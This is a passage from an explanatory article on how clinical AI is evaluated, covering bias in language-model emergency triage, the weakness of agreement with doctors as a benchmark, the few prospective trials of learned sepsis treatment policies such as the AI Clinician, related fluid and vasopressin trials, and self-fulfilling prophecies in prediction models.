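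### One detail and a place in the queue

In *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (2026), a paper in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas used real outcomes as the correct answer. They took emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess, paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, and asked three open language models which patient in each pair should have priority, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026). With neutral clinical information, all three models did well above chance at picking the patient who later deteriorated.

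The researchers then added one detail to that patient's summary. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department switched the models' choice to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising versions of a detail caused this error more often than neutral ones, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status did not consistently shift the choice to the wrong patient.

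These percentages don't show how often harm would occur in a hospital. The detail was added to the patient who was going to deteriorate, so a model that gave frequent visitors less priority could only do worse. If the detail had been added to the other patient instead, the same model might have chosen correctly more often. The figures are also the highest across models and hospitals, and results varied a lot between models.

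The comparison of wording also has a problem, because the two phrases in one pair state different medical facts. One is "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and the other is "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which could be a reason for more concern. It is worrying if a model lowers a patient's priority because of the second phrase, but the tone may not be the cause.

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) also found discriminatory behaviour in triage when it varied 32 details about patients. None of these experiments traces the behaviour to hospital records. Language models could have picked up the same associations from the huge amounts of other human writing they learn from.

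### What agreement with doctors measures

Jarrett and colleagues scored the models against what happened to patients, but earlier work often scored models against staff's judgments. HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024) describes a 2024 test with 10,000 pairs of emergency visits, in which the correct answer was the patient with the higher recorded severity score. According to Healthcare Dive, the model chose that patient 89% of the time, about as often as a doctor who reviewed some of the pairs. This shows that the model could reproduce triage decisions, but not that the decisions were right. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) criticises the test for using notes that staff wrote after triage, when they knew more about the patient.

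Using hospital admission as the correct answer has a similar weakness, because a doctor decides whom to admit. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.93 for models that predict admission or where a patient goes next. For critical care or deterioration, the pooled AUC from four studies was 0.874. Deterioration reflects the patient's health more directly, though a move to critical care is also partly a doctor's decision.

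Some arithmetic shows when agreement is informative. Suppose a question has two possible answers, doctors are right with probability $q$, the AI is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

If doctors are right 80% of the time, the results are as follows.

| AI system | Correct | Agrees with doctors |
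|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Better than doctors, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 74% |
| As good as doctors, unrelated mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Exact copy of doctors | 80% | 100% |

Agreement ranks the first three systems correctly even though the doctors are wrong a fifth of the time, which is a good argument for using it when a system learned from an independent source. It fails for the copy, which gets the highest score but is no better than the doctors. A system trained on the same clinicians' decisions is likely to share many of their mistakes, so agreement is least reliable for the kind of software most often tested this way.

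For some questions, clinicians' judgments are the best answer available. Sepsis has no definitive test, and whether a note is insulting is a matter of judgment. Outcomes can also mislead. If a triage nurse sends a patient straight to a doctor who prevents a collapse, the good outcome doesn't mean that the patient could have waited. Dismissing doctors' judgment is dangerous too. In the heart-attack research, a model without their information greatly overestimated how many untested patients had a blockage. Comparing a model's advice with doctors' decisions is useful for finding strange advice that deserves a second look, provided nobody assumes that the doctor was always right.

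### Getting better answers

Later events are the most direct remedy where they exist, because a heart attack can bring a patient back to hospital whether or not the first doctor suspected it. They are also incomplete. Apart from deaths, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could count only events that brought patients back to the same health system. Someone also has to choose which recorded event counts as the outcome. In his slides *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer calls the definition of a heart attack "a data question" and asks whether to use a blood marker of heart damage or a pattern on the electrocardiogram.

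A hospital can also test a small random sample of patients who appear to be at low risk. In the invented example, testing 100 of the 800 people who look well would find about five blockages, a rate of 5% with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. This range excludes both analysts' assumptions, 0% and 30%. Each person tested represents eight people in the group, so the estimate for the whole group is 40 missed cases, which matches the true number in the example.

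Random testing works less well for rare diseases. If only one person in 1,000 had the disease, 100 random tests would find no cases about 90% of the time. Random testing is also hard to justify when the test is dangerous. A catheter examination can cause a stroke or kidney failure, so a hospital would have to start with a safer test, such as a blood test, or use existing differences between shifts, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did.

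When the correct answer has to come from people, several graders are better than one. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But voting doesn't correct mistakes they share. For example, three radiologists using the same arthritis scale would all miss the signs of pain that the scale leaves out.

A model can sometimes reveal mistakes in the labels it is scored against. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* trained a model on intensive care notes that people had labelled, and the model matched their labels 97.2% of the time. It also found stigmatising notes that the labellers had missed. A plain accuracy score counts those finds as errors, so reviewing the disagreements can improve the labels as well as the model.

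When evaluating alarms, analysts should count only predictions made before the first sign that clinicians suspected the disease, and compare patients over similar lengths of time. They should also report how many cases the alarm caught before anyone acted. These measures still miss patients whose illness nobody recognised, who would benefit most from an early warning. Finding those patients requires checking later outcomes or testing patients at random.

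## What tests on new patients have shown

The surest way to find out whether a learned treatment policy helps patients is to try it on new patients and compare them with others who get ordinary care. Researchers have rarely done this. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare, published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 relied entirely on old records, two used a simulator, and three included a prospective human trial, which follows patients from the time they enroll.

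None of the three trials was about sepsis. One was a 2023 proof-of-concept trial of blood sugar control in type 2 diabetes. Another, also from 2023, dealt with deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which uses implanted electrodes. The third was a 2026 pilot study of a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery. Proof-of-concept and pilot studies mainly test whether a system works in practice and deserves a larger trial. They are usually too small to show that patients do better than under ordinary care. Blood sugar is also an easier target than sepsis because a test shows within hours whether a dose worked, while survival in sepsis can take weeks to establish and depends on dozens of decisions.

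The count covers only policies learned from stored data. According to Zhao, phone-based health programmes randomise people more often, but they frequently measure short-term changes in behaviour instead of lasting health. The 2026 review *From Protocols to Phenotypes* reports that most AI models in intensive care are still in development or validation.

### The AI Clinician in London hospitals

The AI Clinician's developers called for trials in 2018 and have since planned a series of studies leading up to one. In the first, XP1, the software ran on real patients' data but the doctors in charge did not see its advice, a method known as *silent running* or "shadow mode". Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed the recommendations instead. Imperial College London's registry entry, *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, gives a planned size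 of 15 patients, which is enough to expose obvious faults but far too few to measure an effect on survival. According to the same entry, the developers expect the software to cut deaths by 10% in relative terms, based on old records.

The second study, XP2, would put the software on bedside computers in four London intensive care units. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* sets a target of 64 participants, including the doctors. The researchers plan to record how often the system fails or responds late, whether doctors agree with its doses, and whether they would change a prescription because of it. They would also ask whether a doctor would step in if a machine were about to give the dose automatically. The study has no comparison group and does not plan to measure survival, because its aim is to prepare for a large randomised trial.

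In 2026 Imperial College London still listed XP2 as not yet enrolling. That listing may be out of date, since XP1 is still listed as "enrolling" although the XP2 entry describes it in the past tense. But eight years after its publication, the best-known learned policy for sepsis is not among the three that Frost and colleagues found had been tested in a human trial.

### What doctors do with the advice

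Some of the same researchers have tested how doctors react to such advice, using a mannequin as the patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave 38 intensive care doctors six simulated sepsis cases each. The doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation, and could then change the doses. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. The researchers wrote all the recommendations and made a third of them unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

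Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior colleague's opinion are counted. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. If 50 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would let through eight or nine unsafe ones and stop about 275 safe ones. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that doctors might miss a larger share of errors in practice, because the unsafe doses in the experiment were deliberately extreme. The screen also explained each recommendation, but doctors looked at the explanations no more often when the advice was unsafe.

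In another simulation, 24 clinicians used a simplified version of the AI Clinician on four cases. Most of them accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected others, according to HospiMedica's *AI-Based System to Recommend Clinical Treatments for Sepsis Patients in ICU*. This matters for the policy scoring discussed in earlier sections, because a doctor who accepts the extra vasopressor but keeps the fluid at its usual level is following neither the software's policy nor the doctor's own, and nobody has estimated how well that combination works. A trial would have to test the doctor and the software together.

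### Randomised trials of less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, and two large randomised trials have tested strategies that also favour less fluid and more vasopressor. CLOVERS, published in 2023, tested 24 hours of restricted fluid in patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. It showed no reduction in deaths by hospital discharge, according to Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), who ran the second trial, ARISE FLUIDS.

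ARISE FLUIDS enrolled 1,000 emergency patients at 51 sites in three countries. All had a raised lactate level and blood pressure that was still low after at least a litre of fluid. Doctors gave half a vasopressor straight away and only small amounts of further fluid. The other half got more fluid first, and a vasopressor later if they needed it. The analysis covers the 963 patients for whom the researchers had consent.

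| | Less fluid, early vasopressor | More fluid, later vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 481 | 482 |
| Median fluid in the first 24 hours | 1.1 litres | 2.2 litres |
| Received a vasopressor within 24 hours | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| Median days alive and out of hospital by day 90 | 76 | 76 |
| Deaths by day 90 | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Fluid on the lungs | 0.6% | 5.0% |

The main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, was the same in both groups. The relative risk of death with less fluid was 1.14 (95% interval 0.85 to 1.54), so the trial is compatible with anything from 15% fewer deaths to 54% more. That range includes the 10% cut that the AI Clinician's developers hope for. Fluid on the lungs was clearly less common in the group given less fluid. Peake and colleagues caution, however, that doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting, which could have affected how often they reported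 it.

These results are evidence against the idea that doctors generally give too much fluid and start vasopressors too late, at least in the first day of emergency care. They do not show that the AI Clinician's advice is wrong, because that advice varies from patient to patient, and a trial that compares the average results of two strategies can miss the benefit of choosing the better one for each patient.

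| | Deaths with less fluid | Deaths with more fluid |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 15% | 20% |
| Second kind | 15% | 10% |
| All patients | 15% | 15% |

A trial would find no difference at all. Yet a policy that gave each patient the better option would bring deaths down to 12.5%. A policy that always chose wrongly would raise them to 17.5%, and one that guessed would leave them at 15%. If the policy chooses correctly for a share $q$ of each kind, the death rate is

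$$17.5\% - q \times 5\%$$

The benefit therefore depends entirely on whether the software can tell the two kinds of patient apart, and confounding makes that hard to learn from records. Peake and colleagues found no meaningful difference in the effect by age, sex, lactate, severity of illness, source of infection or earlier fluid. This is mild evidence against there being large groups of patients who respond differently and whom doctors could easily identify. Software might still find a subtler pattern by combining dozens of measurements, but its supporters would have to show this by randomising patients between its advice and usual care.

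### A trial of two vasopressin thresholds

OVISS, the study of when to add vasopressin, is closer to a direct test. In clinical records, patients who start vasopressin at a higher dose of norepinephrine die more often. Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, attributes this to how ill they already were, not to the timing. Separating the effects of illness and timing requires choosing when to start the drug by something other than the patient's condition.

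VASSPR, a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, compares two thresholds for starting vasopressin in patients with septic shock. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the design in the trial's published *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan*. Each hospital alternates monthly between recommending vasopressin when norepinephrine, or an equivalent dose of similar drugs, reaches 0.1 µg/kg/min and recommending that doctors wait until it reaches 0.4. A random draw determined which threshold each hospital used first. Patients belong to the group in force when they first receive a vasopressor for septic shock, whatever their doctors then do. Because the severity of a patient's illness cannot affect which threshold is in force, the groups should be alike in both recorded and unrecorded ways. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

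VASSPR's two thresholds lie on either side of the OVISS rule's median starting dose, which was 0.20 in the outside databases, against 0.37 for doctors. The higher threshold is close to the doctors' median, and the lower one would usually start the drug earlier than the rule. But each VASSPR threshold is a single number applied to every patient, whereas the OVISS rule bases the timing on a patient's changing measurements, and 13% of patients would not get the drug at all under it.

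VASSPR fits the description of a trial that, according to *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt, found no reduction in deaths with earlier vasopressin. That result would be consistent with OVISS, in which a blanket rule of starting vasopressin two hours into shock also showed no benefit. It would make early vasopressin for all patients look unpromising, but would not show whether the software can pick the right patients.

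Peltan and colleagues' trial might not even rule out a benefit as large as the one in OVISS. They planned to enrol 2,050 patients, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 33% to 27.6%, or 5.4 percentage points. They expected about 1,445 of those patients to reach the lower threshold, and 40% of these to die under the later strategy. If the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 applied to them, about five fewer per 100 would die, or 3.5 fewer per 100 across the whole trial. By rough arithmetic, the trial would have only about a 45% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

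A direct test would randomly assign hospitals or months either to show doctors the OVISS recommendation or to let them decide alone. No one has run this test, so there is no evidence from new patients that the rule outperforms doctors. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

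### From silent running to a randomised trial

Zhao recommends testing in stages, from old records to patients, and requiring stronger evidence as the risk rises. Each stage can expose problems that the previous one could not.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cases | Whether doctors notice and reject bad advice | How they act under pressure with real patients |
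| Silent running | Missing data, delays, strange advice | Whether following the advice would help |
| Advice shown to all doctors | How often they follow it, and what gets in the way | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | The effect on patients of giving doctors the advice | Whether the effect holds elsewhere or lasts |
| Monitoring after adoption | Changes in patients, advice and results | What caused those changes |

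Silent running matters because hospitals and patients change. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, the AI Clinician was trained on data from patients treated between 2001 and 2012. Running it silently in London can show whether it receives the measurements it needs and whether the doses it recommends make sense for patients treated under today's guidelines.

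Testing software on new patients while doctors still choose the treatment is a much weaker test of a treatment policy than of a prediction. If the software predicts that a patient will die within a day, researchers can wait a day and check. If it recommends a higher dose than the doctor gives, they never see the result of the higher dose. They can compare patients whose care happened to match the advice with the rest, but this is the same analysis that produced the AI Clinician's U-shaped curve, and it has the same confounding.

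Researchers can also ask doctors to judge the advice. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, a protocol from the University of Pennsylvania, describes a survey that tests whether clinicians can tell AI treatment plans from human ones and asks whether they consider the plans safe. Such a survey costs little, puts no patient at risk and can catch dangerous advice, but it has the same weakness as any test that takes doctors' judgment as the standard.

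A tool that does well in early tests may not help patients. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old data but worsened patients' outcomes when hospitals used it. An alert can interrupt a doctor at a bad moment or prompt a harmful change in treatment, and records from before the alert existed contain neither effect.

### Are trials too slow?

Developers can fairly object that trials take years and cost a great deal, and that the software may be obsolete by the end. ARISE FLUIDS needed four years to enrol 1,000 patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

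$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The AI Clinician's developers expect it to reduce deaths by 10% in relative terms. In the ARISE FLUIDS group that got more fluid, 14.4% of patients died, so a reduction of that size would lower the death rate to about 13%. A trial would need nearly 9,000 patients per group, or about 18,000 in all, to detect that difference. Enrolling them at the pace of ARISE FLUIDS would take about 70 years.

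VASSPR addresses much of this well. It takes its data from routine hospital records, builds the recommendation into the ordering software, and includes every adult who gets a vasopressor for septic shock. Its organisers expected 2,050 patients in 16 months. Its patients are also sicker, so fewer are needed to detect a given relative cut in deaths. With a 33% death rate, detecting a 10% relative cut would take about 6,200 patients, or roughly four years at the planned pace. Randomising whole hospitals by month would raise the number needed somewhat, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results.

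This design would not suit every learned policy. VASSPR's ethics board waived individual consent partly because both thresholds are within normal practice and doctors can override them. The first reason would not apply to software that recommended doses few doctors give. Doctors might also carry habits learned from the software into the months when it is switched off, which would make the two groups more alike and hide some of the software's effect.

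The length of a trial also has to be weighed against the harm a wrong decision could do. If software that gives slightly harmful advice spreads to hundreds of hospitals, it could do more damage than a four-year delay, and without a comparison group the damage might go unnoticed. If the software is as good as its developers hope, patients lose by waiting. Old records can't be used to tell which is true, so trials are still needed, and the argument about speed is a better reason to make them cheaper than to skip them.

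### How software changes the next set of records

Once doctors act on software, it influences their later records. A prediction can then help cause the outcome it predicts, which is called a *self-fulfilling prophecy*. In 2025, van Amsterdam and colleagues described predictions that harm patients in this way while remaining accurate.

Suppose a model predicts a poor outlook for 100 patients and a good outlook for another 100. With full treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would die. In one hospital, doctors who see the predictions stop treating the first group early, and 90 of them die. In another, doctors give the first group extra care, and only 30 die. In both hospitals, 20 of the second group die, as they would have with full treatment.

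| | Deaths, poor outlook | Deaths, good outlook | Total deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model was in use | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 | 0.71 |
| Doctors give up early | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 110 | 0.85 |
| Doctors give extra care | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 50 | 0.57 |

The AUC rises when using the model leads to 30 more deaths and falls when using it prevents 30. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would therefore keep the model when it does harm and withdraw it when it helps.

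Comparing predicted with actual death rates would reveal a change, since the model predicted that 60% of the first group would die and 90% did. But if the developers retrained the model on the new records, it would learn to predict 90% and look accurate again, and doctors would have even more reason to give up. A match between predicted and actual rates both before and after the model comes into use is not reassuring either. If the mix of patients is the same, the match means that each group is dying at the same rate as before, so the model has made no difference to survival.

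*Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead developer of the AI Clinician, lists self-fulfilling prophecies among the problems in sepsis data. It also raises the possibility that in some of these cases clinicians correctly recognised that a patient was dying. That may be right, and more treatment might only have prolonged those patients' suffering. Researchers cannot tell from the death rate alone whether clinicians were correct or gave up too soon. They would need to know what the patients wanted and what their chances were with full treatment, and records of care that stopped early don't show those chances.

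Treatment recommendations change the records in another way. Suppose doctors used to give vasopressin to 50 of every 100 patients with similar measurements, and software now recommends it for all of them. If doctors agree 95 times out of 100, only five patients go without. Doctors had a reason to overrule the software for those five, perhaps because the patient was plainly recovering or close to death. The next version of the software would have to learn what happens without vasopressin from these five patients, and the records may not show why doctors withheld it. There would be less overlap and more confounding than before the software arrived.

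Hospitals can limit the damage by logging what the software recommended, whether the doctor saw it, and why the doctor overruled it. They can protect themselves more strongly by continuing some of the randomisation after the trial, for example by hiding the advice in a few randomly chosen months. They could then see how patients fare without the software, and they would have records in which patients were treated with or without its help at random rather than by a doctor's judgment of the patient.
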